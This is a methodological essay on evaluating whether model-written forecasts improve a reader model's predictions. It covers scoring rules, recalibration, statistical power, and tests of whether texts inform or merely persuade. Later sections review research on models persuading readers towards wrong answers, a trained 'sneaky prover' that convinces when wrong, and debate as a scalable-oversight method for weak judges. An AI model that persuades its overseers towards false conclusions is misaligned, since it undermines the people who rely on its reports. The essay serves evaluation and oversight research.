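Suppose the reader gives an event a 40% chance, reads the writer's forecast of 80%, and then answers 70%. The reader has moved 30 of the 40 points between its first forecast and the writer's, so its weight on advice is 0.75. Its Brier score improves by 0.27 if the event happens and worsens by 0.33 if it doesn't.

If the true probability is *p*, the expected gain is 0.27*p* − 0.33(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.55. That is the midpoint between 40% and 70%, and the same rule holds for any move, because the expected gain equals

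(*a* − *r*)(2*p* − *a* − *r*)

If the writer's 80% is right, the move improves the reader's score by 0.15 on average, almost as much as the 0.16 from adopting the writer's number. If the reader's original 40% was right, the move worsens the score by 0.09 on average. Giving advice a high weight therefore helps or hurts depending on the writer, and finding out whether the reader also follows wrong forecasts requires a separate test.

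Averaging this weight over many questions causes trouble. If the reader says 48% and the writer 50%, a random change of five points in the reader's next answer produces a weight of 2.5. It is safer to calculate one weight for the whole set,

Σ(*a* − *r*)(*w* − *r*) / Σ(*w* − *r*)²

which gives little influence to questions on which the models already agreed. Random variation can still create a weight where there was no influence. Suppose the reader, asked repeatedly without a text, says 40% half the time and 60% half the time, and the writer says 80%. A fresh copy that ignores the text will answer 50% on average, and the formula gives a weight of 0.10. The experimenter can reduce this error by using the average of several unaided answers as *r*.

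The weight and the share can differ a lot. If the reader moves a fraction *k* of the way to the writer on every question, its new score is

(1 − *k*)*R* + *kW* − *k*(1 − *k*)*D*

where *R* and *W* are the two models' unaided scores and *D* is the mean squared distance between their forecasts. With the invented scores and a typical distance of 20 points (*D* = 0.04), moving halfway gives 0.155 and recovers 70% of the gap. Moving three quarters of the way gives 0.145, exactly the score in the number-only condition. With a typical distance of 30 points, the same three-quarters move gives 0.136, which is better than the writer's own score and a share of 109%. Two forecasters with different errors can average to something better than either.

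A reader of the full text may not beat this arithmetic, though it should. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) mentions a preliminary test in which a model received the reasoning from several runs of a forecasting agent, without their probabilities, and could search further. Its forecasts were worse than the plain average of the runs. The paper gives no figures for this test, but the result agrees with what Alur and colleagues found for a supervisor that only read and did not search.

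### Better judgement or only more caution

A Brier score combines two abilities with a third quantity that no forecaster controls. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives a short derivation. Collect all the questions on which the forecaster gave the same probability *f*, and let *c* be the proportion of them that happened. As with the expected score of a single forecast, the average of (*f* − *o*)² within such a group is (*f* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*). Averaged over all groups, *c*(1 − *c*) equals the variation in outcomes over the whole set minus the part that the grouping explains. So

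Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

where calibration error is the mean of (*f* − *c*)², discrimination is the mean of (*c* − *b*)², and uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), with *b* the proportion of all the questions that resolved yes. Statisticians usually call calibration error "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an analysis of luck and skill in forecasting tournaments, treats the uncertainty term as the score to beat, since anyone who always answers *b* will get it.

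Suppose the reader in the invented experiment, before reading any text, assigns 90% to 200 of the 400 questions and 10% to the other 200. Of the events it assigned 90%, 155 happen (77.5%), and of those it assigned 10%, 45 happen (22.5%). Its calibration error is 0.125², or 0.016, its discrimination is 0.275², or 0.076, and the uncertainty is 0.25. Its score is the calibration error minus the discrimination plus the uncertainty, which is 0.190.

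Suppose the reader now sees a text with no useful information about any of the events but many warnings about how often forecasters are surprised. The reader changes every 90% to 77.5% and every 10% to 22.5%. It is no better at telling the 155 events from the 45, but its calibration error is now zero and its score is 0.174. The gain is 0.016, nearly a third of the gap to the writer.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found something similar in people. In this preregistered experiment, 300 novices judged how likely pictures of white blood cells were to show cancer. They practised with the answers of an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, then judged new pictures without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were less confident than its accuracy warranted. A second group saw recalibrated, more confident probabilities,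 and a third saw only yes-or-no answers.

Calibration error fell by 0.020 in the group that had seen the cautious probabilities and barely changed in the other two. Discrimination in that group rose by 0.010, but this was not distinguishable from the change in the other groups. Most of the advantage came from giving fewer extreme answers. The readers were human and were tested once they could no longer see the AI's answers, but the result suggests that an underconfident writer could produce a larger gain than a well-calibrated one.

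A weak reader may also gain by learning how often questions in the set resolve yes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no news or other context. On the more recent half, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234. It would have scored 0.216 by giving every question the same probability, equal to the proportion that resolved yes. A text that led this model to assign that probability to every question would therefore show a gain of 0.018.

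The remedy is to recalibrate the unaided reader's forecasts before calculating the gain. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each probability *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies by *A*, adds *B*, and converts the result back to a probability. An *A* below 1 pulls every forecast towards 50%, and *B* moves them all up or down. The experimenter chooses the values that best fit the reader's past forecasts to their outcomes. For the invented reader, *A* is about 0.56 and *B* is 0. As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* points out, if someone has only shrunk every answer towards 50% by the same rule, recalibration undoes the change, so any improvement that remains must have come from something else.

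Compared with the recalibrated reader, the four conditions in the invented experiment look like this.

| Condition | Gain over the original reader | Share of gap | Gain over the recalibrated reader | Share of remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.020 | 40% | 0.004 | 13% |
| Redacted forecast | 0.035 | 70% | 0.019 | 56% |
| Number only | 0.045 | 90% | 0.029 | 85% |
| Full forecast | 0.047 | 94% | 0.031 | 91% |

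The reader now seems to have learned very little from the facts. The difference between the redacted forecast and the facts is still 0.015, because both have the same baseline, but one text may have made the reader more cautious than the other. To remove that effect, the experimenter can recalibrate the reader's answers separately in each condition before comparing them. Any remaining difference is then almost entirely in discrimination.

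*A* and *B* must be fitted on questions other than the ones being scored, or the recalibrated reader will look better than it is. Murphy fitted his correction on all the forecasts but one and applied it to the one left out. He warns that the forecasts used for fitting could still include the same question with a different resolution date, which would make the results too favourable. Leaving out every question about the same event avoids this. The correction may also need to differ by source, since Murphy's system tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on economic statistics.

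*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes a more flexible method, which replaces each forecast with an observed frequency and requires only that a higher forecast never gets a lower frequency. This avoids having to group similar forecasts into arbitrary bins. With 20 questions in a bin, chance alone can inflate both calibration error and discrimination by about 0.012, as much as the effect under study. On a few hundred questions, the two-number correction is probably safer.

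The benefit of recalibration will vary with the reader. Murphy found no clear overall benefit for Gemini 3.1 Pro and small gains for Kimi K2.5 in preliminary tests. A much weaker model could have more miscalibration to correct.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and this score is also strictly proper. Moving from 40% to 70% improves the score by 0.56 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.69 if it doesn't. The move therefore improves the expected score when the true probability is above 0.553, which is almost the same threshold as under the Brier score.

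The Brier and logarithmic scores treat moves near 0% and 100% very differently. Suppose a text moves the reader from 95% to 99% and the event doesn't happen. The reader's Brier score worsens by 0.078, about a quarter as much as it would for a move from 40% to 70%. Its logarithmic score worsens by 1.61, more than twice as much as for that move. Under the logarithmic score, a wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite penalty, so researchers limit how extreme a forecast can be. Murphy's system limits its forecasts to between 2% and 98%.

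The choice of limit can affect the result. If a reader gives 0.1% to something that happens, that answer adds 0.017 to its mean logarithmic score over 400 questions. If the limit raises the forecast to 2%, the answer adds 0.010. The experimenter should fix the limit in advance and apply it in every condition.

The logarithmic score suits users for whom a confident mistake would be disastrous. The Brier score gives a steadier average reader gain because its penalty on any one question is at most 1. Both are worth calculating, because a text that improves the Brier score but worsens the logarithmic score has probably helped on most questions and made the reader far too certain on a few. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* credits Bröcker with showing in 2009 that every proper score, not just the Brier score, can be divided into calibration and discrimination.

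### Pairing the questions and repeating the runs

Some questions are much harder than others. Murphy compared 12 versions of a forecasting agent on 400 ForecastBench questions, with five runs each. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions for only 2.7%. If the reader answered one set of questions with the text and another without it, a difference in difficulty between the sets could easily hide the effect of the text.

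The experimenter should therefore use the same questions in every condition and subtract the scores question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide to testing language models, gives the standard error of the mean difference as the standard deviation of these paired differences divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. Suppose the scores in each condition have a standard deviation of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.82. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of

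√(0.20² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.82 × 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.12

With separate sets of questions, the corresponding figure would be 0.28.

A model's answers also vary from run to run. Murphy's agent forecast five times whether the site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. The mean forecast was 57%, but in one run the agent found that the site used static map images, and its forecast was 28%. The site didn't display the name. If an experiment used this run for one condition and a typical run for the other, the results would differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the text.

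Running each condition several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise, but it can't remove the luck in the outcome, since a real event happens only once. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to reduce the noise. A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time may then answer "yes" every time, and averaging more runs would no longer reduce the error.

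Averaging the scores of several runs gives a different result from scoring their average probability. If two runs forecast 20% and 60% and the event doesn't happen, their mean score is 0.20, but their average forecast of 40% scores 0.16. Every condition therefore needs the same number of runs and the same kind of averaging.

This difference also means that a text may produce a gain without improving the reader's judgement, by making its forecasts more consistent. When Murphy had Gemini 3.1 Pro keep a running summary of its evidence and current probability, the typical spread between runs on market questions fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. Even if the average forecast on each question stayed the same, this would improve the mean score of single runs by about 0.008 (0.094² − 0.030²). If the gain disappears when the experimenter scores the averaged probabilities, the text has only made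 the reader more consistent.

### How many questions

Miller's formula for the number of independent questions is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *s*² / *d*²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences and *d* is the true gain the experiment should be able to detect. For a test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning that four in five such experiments would find a significant result, *z*₂ is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 0.12 and a true gain of 0.015,

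*n* = 2.80² × 0.12² / 0.015² ≈ 500

The standard deviation is about 0.12 when the reader typically moves its forecast by 15 percentage points on events with a 20% chance. A pilot run will give a better estimate. With a separate set of questions for each condition and the standard deviation of 0.28, the experiment would need about 2,800 questions per condition.

Detecting half the gain takes four times as many questions, and a true gain of 0.005 would require about 4,500. Li and colleagues compared models on 1,152 to 1,502 recent questions and found five paired differences, ranging from 0.003 to 0.024. They could distinguish only the two largest from zero. The largest was 0.024, between a small and a larger Qwen model. The other was 0.009, between two versions of Claude Opus, and the newer version did worse.

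In the invented experiment with 400 questions, a standard deviation of 0.12 gives a standard error of 0.006. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the redacted forecast and the facts runs from 0.003 to 0.027, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the difference very uncertain. The full forecast beats the number alone by 0.002. Answers in those two conditions would be similar, so their differences might have a standard deviation of only 0.04. Even then, confirming a gain of 0.002 would take more than 3,000 questions.

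Repeated runs can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose that, of the total variance of 0.0144, 0.0040 comes from differences between runs. Five runs per condition would cut this part to 0.0008 and the number of questions from about 500 to 390. Additional runs could not bring the number below about 360. An analysis that treats five runs on 100 questions as 500 separate questions will report far too small an error.

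The same applies to questions that share an event. If they come in groups of five and the gains within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the mean rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, and the experiment needs 1,100 questions instead of 500. Miller gives a formula that estimates this increase from the data by multiplying together the differences from the overall mean for each pair of questions in a group and adding up the products. On one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, the formula gave a standard error three times as large. Offsetting that increase would take nine times as many questions.

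The confidence interval can also be calculated with a bootstrap. A program randomly draws whole groups of questions, with replacement, until it has a set of the original size, then recalculates the gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This also works for the share of gap recovered, a ratio with no simple formula for its error. Each question drawn must be included with all its resolution dates. Murphy's 200 questions from data series produced 591 scored outcomes, and he notes that drawing these one at a time, as some of his own comparisons did, ignores their dependence.

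Seven conditions allow 21 pairwise comparisons, and about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if no text had any effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to a single test of whether any of several models or conditions differ. For individual pairs, *evalci* (2026), a software library for such analyses, applies Holm's correction to every comparison, so that researchers can't correct only for the ones they choose to report. With three comparisons planned in advance, the smallest p-value must be below 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the last below 0.05. Reaching the 0.017 threshold with 80% power takes about 670 independent questions.

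### Getting the probability out of the model

All of this assumes that the recorded number is the reader's forecast. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. In the experiment, a model wrote a note of at most 32 words about a passage. A reader that saw only the note then answered a multiple-choice question about the passage, and the model forecast the probability that the reader would be right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent.

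The researchers calculated the model's forecast from the probabilities it assigned to the five numbers as the start of its reply, instead of letting it write the forecast out. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to one and took the weighted average of the numbers. Many evaluations use this method because it takes little compute and always produces a number. But the prompt quoted the multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the model was about to answer that question first. On a typical passage, the five numbers together had less than a billionth of the probability. Rescaling turned these tiny probabilities into an ordinary-looking forecast, usually close to 10%, although the readers were right about 69% of the time.

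To fix this, Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about" and looked at what came next. The models, notes and permitted answers stayed the same. Averaged over three Qwen3 models and 240 passages, the Brier score improved from 0.475 to 0.254. Forecasts were higher for a case the reader got right than for one it got wrong 62% of the time, up from 49%, which is no better than guessing. The improvement in Brier score is almost 15 times the 0.015 gain detectable with 500 questions.

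The repaired score was still slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so the forecasts discriminated somewhat between cases but were poorly calibrated. Across four models, using the number each model actually wrote gave a slightly better Brier score (0.245 against 0.254) but ranked the cases less well (54% against 61%). One model wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages, so an experimenter who looked only at the Brier score could have preferred forecasts that hardly varied.

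In an experiment on written forecasts, the failure is most dangerous when it affects only some conditions. A text that contains its own question or ends with an instruction could change what the reader answers first, and a reader without a text wouldn't have that distraction. The experimenter should put the text before the question, end every prompt with the same request, and let the reader write its reasoning before its number. Guo and colleagues also recommend reading the model's unrestricted output, which quickly shows whether it is answering the right question. Their other checks require the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

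Missing answers can also produce a false gain. In Murphy's early tests, the running summary seemed to help Kimi K2.5 enormously. But the model submitted forecasts on 82.4% of market questions with the summary and only 6.2% without it, and the system recorded each missing forecast as 50%. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from answering more questions, and Murphy left these results out. Experimenters should report the number of missing answers in each condition and repeat the analysis on only the questions that the reader answered in every condition.

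A further check is to ask fresh copies of the reader for the probability that the event will *not* happen. The two answers should add up to about 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) allows for some random variation and treats a pair such as 50% and 60% as barely inconsistent. Its measure is logarithmic, so a ten-point discrepancy counts for more near 0% or 100%. For example, 89% and 1% is rated more than five times as bad as 50% and 60%. If such failures are common in one condition and rare in another, the experimenter should fix the prompt before interpreting any difference in score.

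## Testing whether the text informs or only persuades

When the writer is usually right, a reader that accepts everything it reads will usually predict better. To test whether the text informs the reader, the experimenter has to examine the reader's predictions when the writer is wrong.

### Following the writer when it is right

An informative text helps the reader judge which forecasts to trust, so the reader moves its own forecast further towards the writer's when the writer is right than when the writer is wrong. This is called selective reliance. A text that only persuades moves the reader's forecast about equally far in both cases.

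The test needs a definition of when the writer is right, because a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong on its own. The simplest definition counts the writer as right if moving towards its forecast would bring the reader's forecast closer to the outcome. If the reader's forecast is 40% and the writer's is 55%, the writer is right if the event happens and wrong if it doesn't.

Suppose the writer is right on 70% of the questions. One reader moves 0.30 (30 percentage points) towards the writer when the writer is right and 0.28 when it is wrong. Its average movement towards the outcome is

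0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.126

Another reader also moves 0.30 towards the right forecasts but only 0.10 towards the wrong ones, which gives

0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.18

If both readers start at 50% on every question, the text improves the first reader's Brier score by 0.039 and the second's by 0.114. The first reader's gain depends almost entirely on having a good writer. If the writer is right only 60% of the time, the first reader's score gets worse by 0.017, while the second's still improves by 0.082.

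### Splitting the results by whether the writer was right

The easiest test uses results the experimenter already has. After the questions resolve, the experimenter compares how far the reader moved when the writer was right with how far it moved when the writer was wrong. With 400 questions and a writer that is right 70% of the time, the groups contain 280 and 120 questions. If movements have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.016. Chance could easily produce the first reader's difference of 0.02, but almost certainly not the second reader's 0.20.

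Comparing movements in percentage points can mislead, though. Suppose the writer forecasts 80% on a group of questions. The reader has some information of its own, so it starts at 70% on the events that happen and 40% on those that don't. If it always moves halfway to the writer's forecast, it moves 5 points when that forecast is right and 20 when it is wrong, even though it gives the forecast the same weight each time. Calculating the weight on advice separately for right and wrong forecasts avoids this problem, because the result is 0.5 for both.

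A reader may give less weight to wrong forecasts even without the text, because it can discount a number that conflicts with information it already has. The experimenter should therefore calculate the same two weights in the number-only condition. If the weights for right and wrong forecasts are 0.5 and 0.4 with the number alone, and 0.7 and 0.6 with the full text, the text has made the reader rely more on all the forecasts but has not made it more selective, since the gap between the weights is still 0.1.

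Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found something similar in people. Each of their 320 participants judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw explanations in one of three styles.

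People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). In some conditions, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs a new test. Participants also learned after each case whether they had been right, whereas a model that starts afresh on every question gets no such feedback.

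### Making the writer argue each side

Splitting the results leaves few wrong forecasts to study, and they probably come from the harder questions. Assigning sides solves both problems. For each question, the writer makes the best honest case for yes in one text and for no in another, without giving a probability in either. Each text goes to a separate, fresh copy of the reader.

Half of the texts now support what happened, so trusting the writer no longer improves a reader's forecasts. A reader that starts at 50% and moves 30 points in whichever direction the text argues will improve its Brier score by 0.21 on half of the texts and worsen it by 0.39 on the other half, which worsens its score by 0.09 on average.

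*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz that included forecasting questions. People chose between two answers while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

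When Claude argued for the right answer, people chose it 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% when a human argued for it. When the answer was wrong, people chose it 45.7% of the time if Claude argued for it and 35.4% if a human did. Claude's advantage was therefore larger when it argued for the wrong answer.

The difference between 88.6% and 45.7% overstates how selective people were, because many would have chosen the right answer anyway. If they would have got 70% right on their own, Claude would have corrected a net 18.6 of every 30 wrong answers and turned a net 15.7 of every 70 right answers into wrong ones. People would still have been selective, since they would have given up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The published rates combine forecasting questions with trivia and questions about illusions, so they don't show how selective people were about forecasts. People also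 followed Claude less as the quiz went on, which a reader without memory can't learn to do.

Model readers may be less selective. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote short arguments for and against one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 commonsense questions. People and 17 models rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows the average ratings for the 50 questions about social situations. Its model ratings come from nine models made by companies other than OpenAI, since models can favour text they wrote themselves.

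| Text shown | Models, right answer | Models, wrong answer | People, right answer | People, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 2.44 | 4.11 | 2.34 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.94 | 3.26 | 3.84 | 2.81 |
| Argument against the answer | 2.42 | 1.99 | 2.72 | 1.85 |
| Both arguments | 3.19 | 2.66 | 3.36 | 2.39 |

A right answer starts closer to the top of the scale, so its rating has less room to rise. We can account for this by measuring each change as a share of the distance left to the end of the scale. Arguments in favour moved the models' ratings 28% of the way to the top for right answers and 32% for wrong ones. Arguments against moved them 43% of the way to the bottom for right answers and 31% for wrong ones. By this measure, misleading arguments (those for wrong answers or against right ones) were at least as effective as honest ones.

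People rated right answers *lower* after reading arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is true. The arguments contained no new evidence and only described circumstances that might apply, so the experiment is a good test of persuasion, but readers might be more selective about a forecast that contains facts.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar weakness on questions of fact. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and the climate after another model had argued for one side. Both became more accurate when that side was correct and much less accurate when it was not.

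The writer may not argue both sides equally well. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models persuade best when they defend what they believe, although their arguments can be more elaborate when they defend the opposite. A reader may therefore follow the better-argued side because the evidence for it is stronger, or only because the writer argues better for the side it believes. The experimenter can test this by recording the writer's own forecast beforehand and separately analysing the questions where that forecast was wrong. If the reader still favours the correct outcome on those questions, it can't just be following the writer's belief.

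### Asking for persuasion instead of information

The assigned-side test uses texts that the writer would not normally produce. Another test keeps the writer's own forecast and changes only the instructions. The writer is told to explain its probability, including the best evidence against it, in one text and to move the reader's forecast as far as possible in the other. Both texts state the same probability and are about the same length. If the persuasive text moves the reader's forecast further without improving the reader's score, the extra movement came from the presentation.

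Another warning sign is a reader that moves past the writer's forecast. If the phrase "no serious path" in the ports bill forecast moves the reader from 60% to 5%, past the writer's 20%, the weight on advice is 1.375. The reader may have gone lower for reasons other than the wording, so the experimenter should check whether it moves past the writer's forecast less often when the text is neutral.

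Telling a model to write more persuasively doesn't always make its text more persuasive. Marusich and colleagues tested neutral explanations and ones that GPT-4o wrote in a persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People who saw the extreme style did not rely on GPT-4o's predictions significantly more than people who saw no explanation, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. They also took longer to decide. About 23% of participants who saw either persuasive style were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation or none, though the difference was not significant.

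The largest experiments on persuasive models have been in politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

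The most persuasive of eight prompts asked the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. On a 100-point scale of agreement, it moved people 2.29 points further than an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations generally changed opinions more than written text did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, compared with about 9 for a conversation.

Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether people's views became more accurate. Their results show that a text full of factual claims isn't necessarily informative, because some of the claims may be wrong. The experimenter should therefore count the factual claims in the informative and persuasive versions of a forecast, and have someone check a sample from each version. This check matters more when the writer is trained, because a writer rewarded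 for persuasion, like the sneaky prover in Kirchner and colleagues' game, can learn to be convincing when it is wrong.

### Giving the reader both cases

If one-sided texts mislead a reader, showing it the arguments for yes and no together might help. An informed reader should be able to compare them and move its forecast towards the stronger one.

In Palta and colleagues' experiment, showing both arguments instead narrowed the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers, apparently by making every answer look arguable. Without any text, the models rated right answers 1.08 points higher than wrong ones. With both arguments, the difference was only 0.53. For people, it fell from 1.77 to 0.97.

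In a forecasting experiment, this effect could look like an improvement if the reader was already overconfident, so the fair comparison is again with the recalibrated reader. The order of the cases can also matter, so half the readers should see the case for yes first.

Researchers in AI safety have studied a longer version of this test, called debate, since 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and a weaker model or a person judges between them. The aim is to let the judge supervise models that know more than it does. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which only one model argues.

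*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no such advantage. Debate may therefore have worked in the first experiment partly because the debaters quoted useful evidence from the passage.

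*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a version that had a defence but no critic.

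The table shows the gain in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often the judge checked the solution itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
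| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

One-sided defences made judges more likely to accept a solution whether or not it was correct. In the three pairs where the critic helped, it did so mainly by reducing this overacceptance. The judges checked its objections, for example by working through an input on which the program was supposed to fail. In the other two pairs, the judges more often just summarised what the critic had written. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judges at recognising correct solutions, so the judges had little to gain from them. Five pairs are too few to separate these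 two explanations.

Elasky and colleagues found that a single statement from the critic produced the whole gain from debate, and that further rounds added nothing. Someone testing written forecasts could add one independent critique to each text and see whether the reader becomes more selective, although a forecast is harder to check than a program.

The most recent results are less encouraging for model readers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about 100 claims on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Among judges given a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may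 have been a return to chance.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debates, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this change was not quite significant.

Carro and colleagues also gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, true or false background beliefs through its instructions. A consultant that argued for the right answer half of the time lowered the judge's accuracy from 92% to 75% when the beliefs were true and raised it from 11% to 21% when they were false. Debate raised accuracy from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and lowered it from 13% to 8% with false ones. The consultant moved the judge away from its starting point whether the beliefs were true or false, while debate left it slightly more attached to that starting point. The judge didn't rely selectively on correct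 arguments in either setup, so an experimenter who finds that a reader resists wrong forecasts after reading arguments for both sides should check that it doesn't also resist right ones.

### When more evidence makes forecasts worse

Text can also mislead a reader without making an explicit argument. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), small openly available models forecast 500 ForecastBench questions with and without news articles. Only 15% of the questions resolved yes.

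Even genuine news made some of the forecasts worse. Qwen2.5-7B's Brier score worsened from 0.159 without news to 0.250 with it. The articles contained some useful information, because the model became slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't. But its average forecast also rose from 33% to 49%, which hurt its score much more than the information helped. News tends to report that something might happen, and the model seems to have taken coverage of an event as a sign that it was likely.

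When the researchers told the same model to pay attention to base rates and gave it fewer articles, it scored 0.184 with genuine news. Adding fabricated articles that contradicted its forecasts worsened the score to 0.372, and adding balanced articles on the same subjects worsened it to 0.227. Fabricated articles arguing for a "no" answer slightly improved it, to 0.177, probably because most questions resolved no. All of these scores are worse than the 0.127 from answering 15% every time, so the models were poor forecasters even with genuine news, and stronger readers might be harder to mislead.

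Lu and Zhang found that the misled model described the fabricated reports as confirmed developments and played down the base rate. A written forecast could have a similar effect without inventing anything. For instance, it could cite five reports that all repeat the same source, and the reader might count them as five pieces of evidence.

The harm from balanced articles suggests another control condition, in which the reader sees a balanced text about the same event with no conclusion and no new facts. This tests whether the reader overreacts to any discussion of the event, which a text on an unrelated subject can't do. If the balanced text changes the reader's prediction as much as the written forecast does, the reader is responding more to the subject than to the argument.

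### Features of accurate and convincing texts

Another way to detect persuasion is to identify which features of a text the reader responds to. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* used GPT-4o to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in 55,463 short rationales, and these patterns are candidate features.

Forecasts were more accurate when the rationale fitted the stated probability, used specific facts and considered timing. They were less accurate when it showed extreme confidence, confirmation bias, oversimplification or reliance on gut feeling. A score combining these patterns was better for identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. Accuracy rose clearly with the score in the lowest-scoring third of the rationales and hardly at all above it.

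Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the rationales for usefulness without seeing the probabilities. Their ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's combined score. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (using the square root of the word count), which was almost unrelated to accuracy. The raters also largely ignored extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign when the researchers considered all the features together.

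People can judge rationales somewhat better than this. In a later study of 42,809 rationales, helpfulness ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly above the 0.16 for the combined score. The earlier raters had to judge how well each text followed a checklist from their forecasting training, which may have encouraged them to reward long and thorough answers.

An experimenter can measure the same preferences directly in model readers. Suppose the reader's weight on advice is 0.8 for the longest third of the written forecasts and 0.5 for the shortest third, and the writer is equally accurate in both. The reader is then probably giving credit for length. To confirm this, the experimenter can have the writer lengthen some forecasts without adding facts or reasons and show them to fresh copies of the reader. The same test works for confident wording. The features associated with accuracy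 may be less useful for model-written forecasts, since they come from people's rationales, which had a median length of 35 words. Models can write pages that mention base rates and timing whether or not the forecast is good.

### Is it wrong to be persuaded?

One objection is that a good forecast should persuade. If the evidence supports 70%, a reader at 50% should move to 70%, and that move is right even if the event doesn't happen. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive prompt was a request for facts and evidence, which a sensible person would also want from a forecaster.

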